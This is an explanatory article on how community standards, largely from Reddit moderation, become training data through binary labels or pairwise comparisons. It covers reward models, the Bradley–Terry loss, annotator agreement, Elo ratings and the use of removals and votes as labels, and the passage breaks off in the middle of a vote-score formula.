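# Learning disputed community standards from binary labels or pairwise preferences, and measuring annotator agreement

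## How a community's standards become training data

A machine learning model can learn a community's standards from people's judgements of its comments, or of replies that a language model might post there, and then predict what the community will accept. Moderators can use such a model to find comments that need removing, and developers can use it to change how a chatbot writes. An annotator is anyone whose judgements go into the data, whether a paid worker, a community member or a moderator. Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has misread a comment, but often the members really do differ over what belongs in their community, and then careful annotators will keep giving opposite answers about the same comment.

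A community standard, or norm, is what members of a community treat as acceptable there, whether or not anyone has written it down. Much of the research on these standards uses Reddit, a website with more than a million forums, called subreddits, on subjects from basketball to depression. Reddit's own policies apply to every subreddit, and each subreddit also has its own moderation process. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) divides this process into stages: volunteer moderators set rules, members or automated tools report posts that seem to break them, and moderators review the reports and decide what to remove.

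### Norms at three scales

Written rules cover only part of what moderators enforce. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) treats a rule as a norm that somebody has made formal, and notes that about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules. The researchers therefore looked for norms in the comments that moderators removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they logged comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, collecting 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits.

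For each of 100 subreddits, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish that subreddit's removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed each comment if it had been posted there. They used the pattern of agreement among the classifiers to identify norms at three levels.

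Macro norms hold across nearly the whole site. At least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal for comments that break them. The study lists eight macro norms, including norms against racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links and abuse of moderators.

Each of the 21 meso norms applies within a group of subreddits but mostly not outside it. Moderators remove jokes and personal reactions in a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians. In another group, which includes r/videos and r/gifs, they remove comments that only express thanks.

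Micro norms are specific to one subreddit. The 15 listed come from four subreddits whose classifiers did not fit into any group. In r/askscience, for instance, moderators remove half-remembered theories from high-school science.

The evidence is weaker for norms shared by fewer communities. The classifiers were imperfect, with an average F1 score of 71%. F1 is high only when a classifier catches most removals and raises few false alarms. Individual errors hardly matter when 96 classifiers agree about a comment, but when only one out of a hundred flags it, the cause may be a local norm or that classifier's mistake. The names of the norms are also outsiders' interpretations. Three annotators looked at ten comments for each of 100 topics, and for 32 topics they could not tell which norm the comments had broken. It seems safe to conclude that local norms exist, but I would put less weight on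 any particular entry in the list of 15.

Subreddits' written rules are further evidence of shared norms. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces these rules from 2011 to 2023, and in its largest cluster, of 634 subreddits, moderators adopted a rule on civility or harassment early and rarely departed from it. A norm shared across the whole site can still vary in strength. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each subreddit's removals and used it to score single words and phrases from 0 to 1 by how strongly they pointed to removal. The word "mod", which often comes up in complaints about moderators, scored 0.18 in one subreddit and 0.99 in another.

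What members reward divides in much the same way. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits and had the language model GPT-4o name the traits that might have earned the votes. Humour turned up in every subreddit in the 2016 data. But 47 of the 64 categories for that year appeared in fewer than a quarter of the subreddits. (When two people checked a sample, 77% of the traits were really present in the comments, so the counts are approximate.)

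### The same comment in different forums

Subreddits differ on whether comments should tell personal stories. The rules of r/legaladvice class personal anecdotes as off-topic, and r/science bars them unless they come from professionals. But in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum for women's perspectives, the same study found "personal" among the traits of highly upvoted comments in both years it examined. Subreddits also differ on advice. The rules of r/depression forbid members to recommend treatments or self-help strategies. Kim and colleagues, however, found one subreddit whose moderators were unusually tolerant of intrusive advice, and suggest that people go there to be told what to do.

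Scores for swearing also vary between subreddits. The phrase "holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics, 0.78 in r/Games and 0.84 in r/history. These scores are useful for comparing subreddits, but they are not removal rates, because Kim and colleagues trained on data in which half the comments had been removed, compared with about 5% on Reddit. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), a study of a tool for following long discussions, a moderator of a gaming subreddit said that phrases a toxicity detector flags can be praise among players.

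A rudeness detector is therefore a poor substitute for a model of local standards. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) matched removed comments from 3,200 subreddits to the rules that moderators cited, and found that only 55% had broken rules on incivility or hate speech. Politeness alone is also not enough to earn approval. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the comments that 15 communities had upvoted most by choosing the least toxic ones, and did slightly worse than chance.

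Including the written rules in the prompt did not help ChatGPT predict removals in tests by Kim and colleagues. Its average F1 was 0.70 when the prompt named the subreddit and 0.68 when it included the official rules. BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.81 after training on each subreddit's own removals and 0.73 after training on pooled data without subreddit names. Past decisions evidently contain information about local practice that the rules leave out.

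### Labels, comparisons and the models that learn from them

Annotators can record a judgement in two basic formats. The first is a binary label, which records one annotator's judgement that one item is desirable or undesirable. A moderator's decision to remove a comment can serve as a binary label. The labelled items can be unrelated, such as a joke about a football match and a question about rent, and nobody has to find an acceptable counterpart for each unacceptable comment. Such labels make up unpaired data.

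A pairwise preference, or comparison, is one annotator's judgement that one of two items is better than the other. For language models, the two items are normally replies to the same prompt. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as (x, y⁺, y⁻). Annotators can also rank several replies at once, and a ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons.

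Binary labels and pairwise preferences record different information. An annotator who prefers one reply to another may find both acceptable, or neither, while labeling both replies desirable doesn't show which one the annotator thinks is better.

Either format can train a model that judges content. A classifier takes an item and returns a probability, such as a 90% chance that moderators would remove it. Park and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of each comment so that the same comment could get different predictions in different subreddits. A reward model takes an item and returns a score, which is higher for items that annotators are expected to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard reward model that learns from comparisons and a variant, called an outcome reward model, that learns from individually labeled items. Classifiers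 and reward models overlap, since a model that predicts a community's approval can also rank candidate replies, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

Developers can use judgements to change what a language model writes. In the method Lambert describes, they start with a model that can follow requests, train a reward model on comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before training on feedback. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *KTO* that without this penalty, pursuing reward may worsen other qualities of the text, such as its grammar. Two later methods need no separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization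 (KTO) trains it on binary labels.

### The logistic function and log loss

A model's raw score can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function, written σ, converts one into the other:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The result approaches 1 as the score increases and 0 as it decreases, but never reaches either.

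Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Training changes the model in small steps that lower the average loss over all the judgements.

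For a binary label, let s be the item's score and let y be 1 if the annotator called the item desirable and 0 if not. The loss is

−[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each label. An item with a score of 2 has a predicted 0.88 chance of being desirable, so the loss is 0.13 if the annotator labels it desirable and 2.13 if not.

For a comparison, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores. If the annotator preferred a reply with score r₁ to a reply with score r₂, the loss is

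−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply scored 2 has a 0.73 chance of being preferred to a reply scored 1, and the loss is 0.31 when the annotator does prefer it. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot determine the score at which a reply becomes acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, not a claim that human values are literally a single number.

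### The support forum example

To show what feedback training changes, Lambert compares two answers to someone panicking about a presentation. One bluntly recommends practice, sleep and less worrying. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a quick run-through. Annotators could reasonably differ over which is better. In a support forum, where some people want help and others want someone to listen, they may be disagreeing about what the forum is for.

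Suppose, then, that a member of a small support forum writes that they have hardly slept since losing their job. There are three possible replies:

- Reply A is sympathetic and contains no advice: "I'm so sorry. That sounds exhausting, and you're not alone here."
- Reply B is sympathetic and contains advice: "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. It might be worth talking to a doctor about the sleep."
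- Reply C is blunt advice: "See a doctor about the sleep, and keep your phone out of the bedroom."

Ten annotators who know the forum read the replies carefully and report what they think of them. Six believe that members come to be heard, and rank A over B over C. The other four believe that a reply should help with the problem, and rank B over C over A. Each ranking contains three comparisons (A with B, A with C and B with C), so there are 30 in all.

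The same ten people also give each reply a binary label, desirable or undesirable, which makes 30 labels. A person's ranking does not show how many of the replies they consider desirable, so the example has two versions.

| Annotators | Ranking, best first | Replies they accept in version 1 | Replies they accept in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | A, B, C | A | A and B |
| Four | B, C, A | B and C | B and C |

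In version 1, the six consider any advice inappropriate. In version 2, they still prefer no advice but accept it when it comes with sympathy. The four reject reply A in both versions because it offers no help, and nobody's ranking changes between versions.

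## Choosing what to ask and whom to ask

The ten annotators in the support forum example gave their own opinions, and all of them knew the forum. Someone building a real dataset could instead ask annotators to apply the forum's rules, or hire people who have never visited it. Either decision can change the labels, and so can the choice between single judgements and comparisons.

### A written rule or the annotator's own view

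Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of setting an annotation task. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a rule someone else wrote and set aside their own opinions. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and whoever runs the project expects those views to differ. For the support forum, a prescriptive question might be "Does this reply give advice that the poster didn't ask for?" and a descriptive one "Do you find this reply acceptable here?"

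If the forum had a rule against unrequested advice, all ten annotators could agree perfectly that reply A follows it and replies B and C break it. But in version 2 of the example, all ten accept reply B, so the dataset would mark it as unacceptable even though none of them objects to it.

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked the same annotators whether posts broke Facebook's rules and whether they should be removed. In May 2021, three days after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, they invited Arab Facebook users to send in posts that Facebook had removed. They kept 448 posts, 82% of them about the conflict. They then hired 106 annotators from Arab countries through a crowdwork platform, without mentioning Facebook or the removals, and had ten of them judge each post. The annotators checked the post against each of the five parts of Facebook's Community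 Standards, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed, regardless of the guidelines.

| | Platform's rules | Annotator's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements against the post | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Posts that all ten judged against | 44 | 6 |
| Posts with four to six votes against | 65 | 98 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.522 | 0.366 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. These annotators agreed more about what the rules forbid than about what they themselves would remove.

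The higher figure means that people read the rules in fairly similar ways, not that the rules are a better standard. A ban on replies longer than 50 words would probably get a kappa close to 1. In the Facebook study, annotators agreed that some posts broke the rules but would have left them up, so the share of judgements against the posts fell by about 12 percentage points when they gave their own views. Facebook had removed all 448 posts, but for 236 of them, at least seven of the ten annotators found no violation. Magdy and colleagues leave open whether Facebook misapplied its rules or the annotators misunderstood them.

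Screening the annotators probably also widened the gap. The researchers mixed in 50 control posts with clear answers under the rules and threw out the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right, which removed people who read the rules in unusual ways. They could not screen personal opinions this way, because opinions have no right answers.

The question to ask annotators depends on what the model is for. A model that enforces a written policy needs prescriptive labels, and low agreement on them is a sign that the policy is unclear or the annotators are careless. A model meant to learn what members accept needs descriptive labels, and low agreement on those may mean that members actually disagree.

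A project could also ask a question in between, which is what the average member would accept. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) note a legal precedent in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*. In 1957 the US Supreme Court defined obscenity by the judgement of an average person applying community standards. But annotators in a minority would then report the majority's view, and the approval share (the fraction of annotators who label an item desirable) would no longer count their own.

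### Members, moderators or outsiders

Outsiders are the easiest annotators to hire, and they may be good enough for a clearly written rule. They are much less useful for unwritten norms, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues' annotators often could not identify from the removed comments. Moderators know how a forum enforces its rules, but they are few and may be stricter or more lenient than its members. The members' views make up the community standard, but those who volunteer to label comments may not be typical.

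Deciding who counts as a member of the community also takes some thought. Magdy and colleagues chose Arab annotators because the posts were in Arabic, while Facebook applies its standards to users everywhere. Only 4% of the people who sent in posts were in Palestine.

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to measure whether classifiers inherit the norms of the people who label their training data. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with each comment rated for toxicity by ten crowd workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested each set on new comments with ratings from each group.

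The classifiers only weakly inherited the differences between men's and women's ratings. Classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. For classifiers trained on women's ratings, the figures were 47% and 43%. The share caught therefore differed by one percentage point depending on who labelled the training data, and by four depending on who labelled the test data. The weights that the classifiers gave to words showed some sign of inheritance. The most offensive terms tended to count more heavily in the classifiers trained on men's ratings, and men had rated comments as slightly more toxic on average.

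All the raters were crowd workers, and Binns and colleagues split them by gender mainly because that was easy to do. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much community members differ from outsiders, and that difference could be much larger than the one between genders. It is more useful as a warning about testing, because a developer who both trains and tests a model on outsiders' labels could report good accuracy and never find out that members disagree with it. The risk is greatest when a model moves from one community to another. For example, in 2017 the *New York Times* was moderating readers' comments with Perspective, a Google tool that had grown partly out of the same Wikipedia project.

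A sensible precaution is to record whether each annotator is a member, a moderator or an outsider, and to keep every individual judgement. The developer can then repeat the experiment with the groups that matter in that community.

### The line and the order

Binary labels record whether an annotator finds each reply acceptable, while pairwise comparisons record only which of two replies the annotator prefers. In version 1 of the support forum example, replies B and C get four approvals each, so the labels don't distinguish them, although all ten annotators prefer B. In version 2, B's approvals rise from four to ten, but none of the 30 comparisons changes.

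Narimanzadeh and colleagues use a simple model of toxicity judgments to explain how labels differ from comparisons. Each annotator perceives a comment as having some level of toxicity, θ, and has a personal threshold, t. An annotator labels a comment toxic if θ is greater than t. When comparing two comments, the annotator picks the one with the larger θ, or calls them equal if the difference is too small to notice. The threshold doesn't affect comparisons, so two people who order comments identically will give identical comparisons even if one is far stricter than the other.

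Narimanzadeh and colleagues count this as an advantage because they treat varying thresholds as a source of error. That makes sense for ranking comments by toxicity. For a community standard, though, the thresholds are much of what the developer wants to learn. Members who disagree about whether to tolerate swearing may still agree completely about which comment is ruder.

The dataset in *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains judgements of both kinds. It includes 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Members reply with one of five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or there isn't enough information. The dataset has 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per anecdote, taken only from direct replies to the post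 so that they would be more independent. In one anecdote, the poster had shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven verdicts put the salesperson in the wrong.

For the comparisons, Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the anecdotes' titles, paired them at random and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which action in each pair was less ethical. They collected 10,000 pairs, each judged by at least five workers. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the first as less ethical, but their answers don't show whether any of them thought it was wrong.

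Scruples can't show how the format alone affects people's answers, because the annotators and the material also differed between formats. Forum members judged whole stories, while paid workers judged short phrases. The researchers also vetted the workers with a statistical method that scores people by how well they agree with others, which may have excluded some who held unusual views.

The project kept the count of each verdict for every anecdote, as well as the winning verdict. Lourie and colleagues explain that when a model gives a verdict a probability of 0.5, this can mean either a confident prediction that people will split evenly or complete uncertainty about which verdict they will all choose. They propose a way of training on the counts that lets a model distinguish the two.

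### When ratings and comparisons conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot replies agree. People rated individual replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a reply rated 5 beat a reply rated 4. The two formats disagreed on about 60% of the 500 pairs checked.

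That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45% of the pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, though that was about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side said "equal". Some also seems to come from the question annotators were asked. In one example, the people comparing two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense reply down for its density and for not following the instructions.

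The format also affected the results when the researchers tested models. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies by a small language model. Human judges then measured how often the chosen replies beat those of a stronger model. When the judges made comparisons, training on comparisons had raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were similar, at 4.3 points for comparisons and 5 for ratings. A developer should therefore test a model with the kind of judgement that matters in use, which for moderation is usually whether a comment may stay.

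In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. They compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

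Part of the reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently. One gave an average score of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons also gave more information about each painting, because every expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. The experts had already seen all the paintings once before comparing them, which may have helped a little.

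A ranking from comparisons has no natural units, so the researchers could not tell from it alone whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4. They used the paintings with the closest agreement among expert ratings as fixed points and placed the others around them. Similarly, comments that nearly all members of a community accept or reject could fix the ends of a scale, and comparisons could order the comments in between. This would not settle how high a disputed comment must rank to be acceptable.

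### Ties and order effects

Annotators who find two replies equally good will have to pick one arbitrarily unless they can report a tie. Bansal and colleagues' human annotators chose "equal" in 30.9% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, so the researchers dropped ties before training their reward model on comparisons. Roger Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check, includes ties. In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, a moderate number of ties improved the ranking because each tie pulled the scores of two similar items together.

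When annotators compare replies against community standards, the usual tie button is ambiguous, because "equal" can mean that both replies are acceptable or that neither is. Replacing it with two buttons, "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable", would recover some of the information about where annotators draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, with almost no extra work for them.

The order in which items appear can also affect the choice. Bansal and colleagues, using GPT-3.5-Turbo as an annotator, ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answer changed. People may remember a pair they have just seen, so a project with human annotators would do better to randomise the sides and repeat a small sample much later. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs per expert, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time.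 All the experts chose the painting labelled A more often than the one labelled B, and one did so 70% of the time. This would point to an order effect if the sides were random.

Language models used in place of annotators can be easier to mislead when they compare two replies than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the reply that a model had judged worse and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each reply separately. When two replies followed the instructions equally well, the judges called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, yet gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. The experiment used four open models and no human judges, so it is a reason to be careful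 with automated comparisons but provides little evidence about human ones.

### How many comparisons, and at what cost

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so a thousand comments make 499,500 pairs. At the 20 cents per comparison that Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid, judging every pair once would cost almost $100,000. Labelling every comment three times would take only 3,000 judgements.

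Fortunately, nobody needs every pair. Narimanzadeh and colleagues turned comparisons into scores with Elo, a rating system from chess. If items a and b have ratings Rₐ and R_b, the expected result for a is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

After the comparison, a's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and b's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k set to 20, a win between two equally rated items moves each rating by 10 points. A win for an item that was 400 points ahead moves each rating by only 1.8 points, because that win was expected. An item can thus get a reasonable rating without being compared with most of the others.

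In simulations, the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. At that rate, ranking 10,000 comments would take about 13 times as many comparisons as ranking 1,000, although there are about 100 times as many possible pairs. The same pattern held with real annotators, who compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate change by how much the participants disagreed. That test was small and used the ranking from the full set of comparisons as its benchmark, so it shows how quickly the ranking settles but not whether it is correct.

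The same simulations compared this method with taking the majority of three labels. They used 512 items and 100 annotators with varying perceptions and thresholds, and measured how well each method recovered the true label. The more the thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to labels. With widely varying thresholds, comparisons still did better when majority voting used up to 13 labels per item and both methods had the same total number of judgements. Three labels are too few for a disputed item. Six of the ten support forum annotators approve of reply A, but a majority of three chosen at random would reject it one time in three.

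However, comparisons had an advantage in the simulation that they would not have in a real project. Elo ratings always average zero, and the researchers labelled an item positive if its rating was above zero. The true boundary between positive and negative items was also at the average, so the comparisons had the right cut-off from the start. Reddit moderators remove about 5% of comments, whereas a cut-off at the average comment would remove roughly half.

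A single comparison does not necessarily take much longer than a rating. Zhao and colleagues' experts took a median of 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair of paintings and 12 to 46 seconds to rate one. But they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre, and the comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took 7. When language models are the annotators, comparisons are cheap but still cost more than ratings. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons in both orders.

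When the items are replies to prompts, the number of comparisons stays manageable because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. Each prompt with five replies needs five labels or at most ten comparisons.

### Starting with labels and moving to comparisons

A project can also use labels for a first pass and save comparisons for the hard cases. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives a method for dividing a fixed budget between thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons when the aim is to find the best few items in a large pool. The method repeatedly picks whichever judgement should reduce the expected error most for its cost. In simulations, it spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, to find out roughly which items were good, then gradually switched to comparisons between items close to the cut-off.

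They assumed that a rating is right 75% of the time and a comparison 85%, and that a comparison costs two or three times as much as a rating. They measured error as the shortfall in quality of the chosen items. Using ratings alone produced an error 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as the mixed method's. Using comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When it cost three times as much, the error from comparisons alone grew by 57% to 167%, compared with 43% to 88% for the mixed method. A simpler plan, which spent half the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons, was usually somewhat worse than the full mixed method but sometimes did about as well.

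For a support forum, this suggests asking members to label a broad set of replies first, then to compare those that seem good enough to serve as examples of how to write there. It is less helpful for deciding what to remove, because Goldberger and Rudi assume that every item has one true quality and that all evaluators share one threshold, and treat differences between evaluators as noise. If the six and the four disagree about what the forum is for, more comparisons will not reveal where either group sets its threshold. A moderation project would do better to spend that money on labels from more members.

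## Using removals and votes as labels

Most communities will never hire annotators or survey their members, but moderators remove comments and members vote on them every day. The records of these actions are large, cheap to collect, and produced by people who know the community. They are also by-products of running a forum, so a comment's removal or score depends on more than whether the community accepts it.

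### Removals as undesirable labels

The simplest way to turn moderation into binary labels is to mark each removed comment undesirable and each surviving comment desirable. Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with a tag, so researchers have to save comments before moderators remove them, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did. Researchers can also search for the messages in which moderators explain a removal to the author. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) uses this method to identify 11.8 million moderation events across 61,261 subreddits, though it misses unexplained removals.

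A removal shows that a moderator or an automated tool acted. Survival is much weaker evidence, because the moderators may never have seen the comment. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many violations moderators miss. They trained classifiers to flag nearly every surviving comment that might break one of Reddit's eight macro norms, then had crowd workers check a sample. In the 97 subreddits studied, moderators removed 4.86% of the violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020.

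Violations made up about 6% of comments in the earlier period. A developer who used 1,000 surviving comments from that time as desirable examples would therefore include about 60 that break a norm enforced almost everywhere on the site. Not all 60 would be oversights, because a few subreddits deliberately allow some of this content. Moderators were least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar comments, and most likely to remove pornography and bigotry. They often review only what members report, so if nobody reported a community's misogynistic comments, a classifier trained on these records could learn that the community tolerates them.

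Some removals have little to do with the comment itself. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined moderation logs in which almost 40% of comments appeared because moderators had put a whole thread under review. Moderators and bots also removed comments because the commenter's account was too new or had a poor reputation score. Developers should exclude such removals when the log gives the reason.

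The two classes should also come from the same period, or the model may learn to recognise when a comment was posted instead of whether it was acceptable. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), who modelled removals and other judgements in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, guarded against this kind of mistake by testing whether each feature that helped a prediction reflected something outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted.

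### When moderators disagree

One label per comment also loses any disagreement among the moderators. Alipour and colleagues studied this disagreement in 24 subreddits that had invited a bot to copy every moderator action to a public feed. The data contain 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments over five years. The researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, in case language models had changed how people moderate.

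Alipour and colleagues called a case disputed if at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions on the same comment. For example, AutoModerator, Reddit's automated moderation tool, might remove a comment for containing a certain word, one human moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. They report that 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total, belonged to disputed cases. Each disputed case contains at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 such cases, or 8% of the comments, rather than the one in seven cases they describe.

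Bots took part in many of the disputes, but the exact share is unclear. The study reports that 46.14% of disputed cases involved at least one bot and the other 53.86% involved only humans. It also reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot's action and ended with a human's, which cannot be true of the same set of cases.

When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and usually a human then approved the comment. Many of these removals look like mistakes. For example, a filter for transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes the letters "tren". A developer who used the bots' removals as labels would teach the model the filters' errors.

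Other disputes are about what the author meant. Trolling was the reason in almost 10% of disputed cases with a usable explanation, compared with 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting rules, which leave less to interpret, accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days, from 11,587 reversals). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The gap could equally reflect rank, since a new moderator may hesitate to overrule someone senior. An average gap of under two months is also consistent with many reversals in which the newer moderator overruled the more experienced one.

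The interpretation matters because the study treats the last action as the true label, on the grounds that this decision stood. If six of ten moderators would approve a comment and four would remove it, the label depends on who acts last. Keeping every human action is better than keeping only the final one, but it still doesn't show what share of moderators would approve the comment. Moderators who agree with a colleague's decision have no reason to act, so their agreement often isn't logged.

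The researchers then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit, half of them disputed and half ending in removal. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals. A coin flip would score about 0.5 on an evenly split sample.

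| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

No model did meaningfully better than chance on disputes among humans. But the models were not good at the undisputed cases either, and they did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so disagreement among moderators can't fully explain the models' poor performance.

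Alipour and colleagues also measured how much a comment's text helps to predict the final decision. If p(y) is the overall frequency of decision y, and p(y | x) is the probability that a trained classifier gives it after reading comment x, the measure is

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

When half of all decisions are removals, a removal's pointwise V-information (PVI) is 0.85 if the classifier gave it a 90% chance and −2.32 if the classifier gave it a 10% chance. Disputes among humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at nearly every point in the distribution, while disputes involving a bot had higher PVI.

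The researchers conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically hard, and that better models may not be enough. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the models were given only the comment and not the conversation around it. One comment that moderators removed after a dispute read, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment." Its PVI was −2.887, which means the classifier assigned removal a probability of only about 7%. Nothing in the comment explains why it was removed, but the rest of the thread might have. The six models were also well behind the leading ones by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do with the full thread.

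The subreddits are unusual too. Most are political or controversial, and the researchers chose those with the most logged activity and enough disputes to study. Moderators who volunteer to publish their decisions may also work differently from those who don't. The rate of disputes could therefore be quite different in a less contentious subreddit, such as one about baking.

### Upvotes as desirable labels

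Removals provide examples of what to avoid, and votes can provide examples of what members like. A Reddit comment's score starts at 1, rises by 1 with each upvote and falls by 1 with each downvote. In their study of hidden values, Goyal and colleagues discarded removed comments, then labelled a comment "high" if it scored above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it scored below the 70th. They left out the comments in between. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) labelled the top quarter "desirable" and the bottom half "undesirable", and left out the quarter in between.

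Percentiles make large and small subreddits comparable, but they fix in advance the share of comments labeled desirable. The second scheme labels half of a subreddit's comments undesirable even if its members would accept all of them.

A low score is therefore a poor reason to call a comment undesirable. Members may have disliked it, but they may also have never seen it, because it appeared late or in a quiet thread. The score doesn't reveal how many people voted, either. If n people vote and a fraction p of them vote up, the score is

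1 + n(2p − 1)

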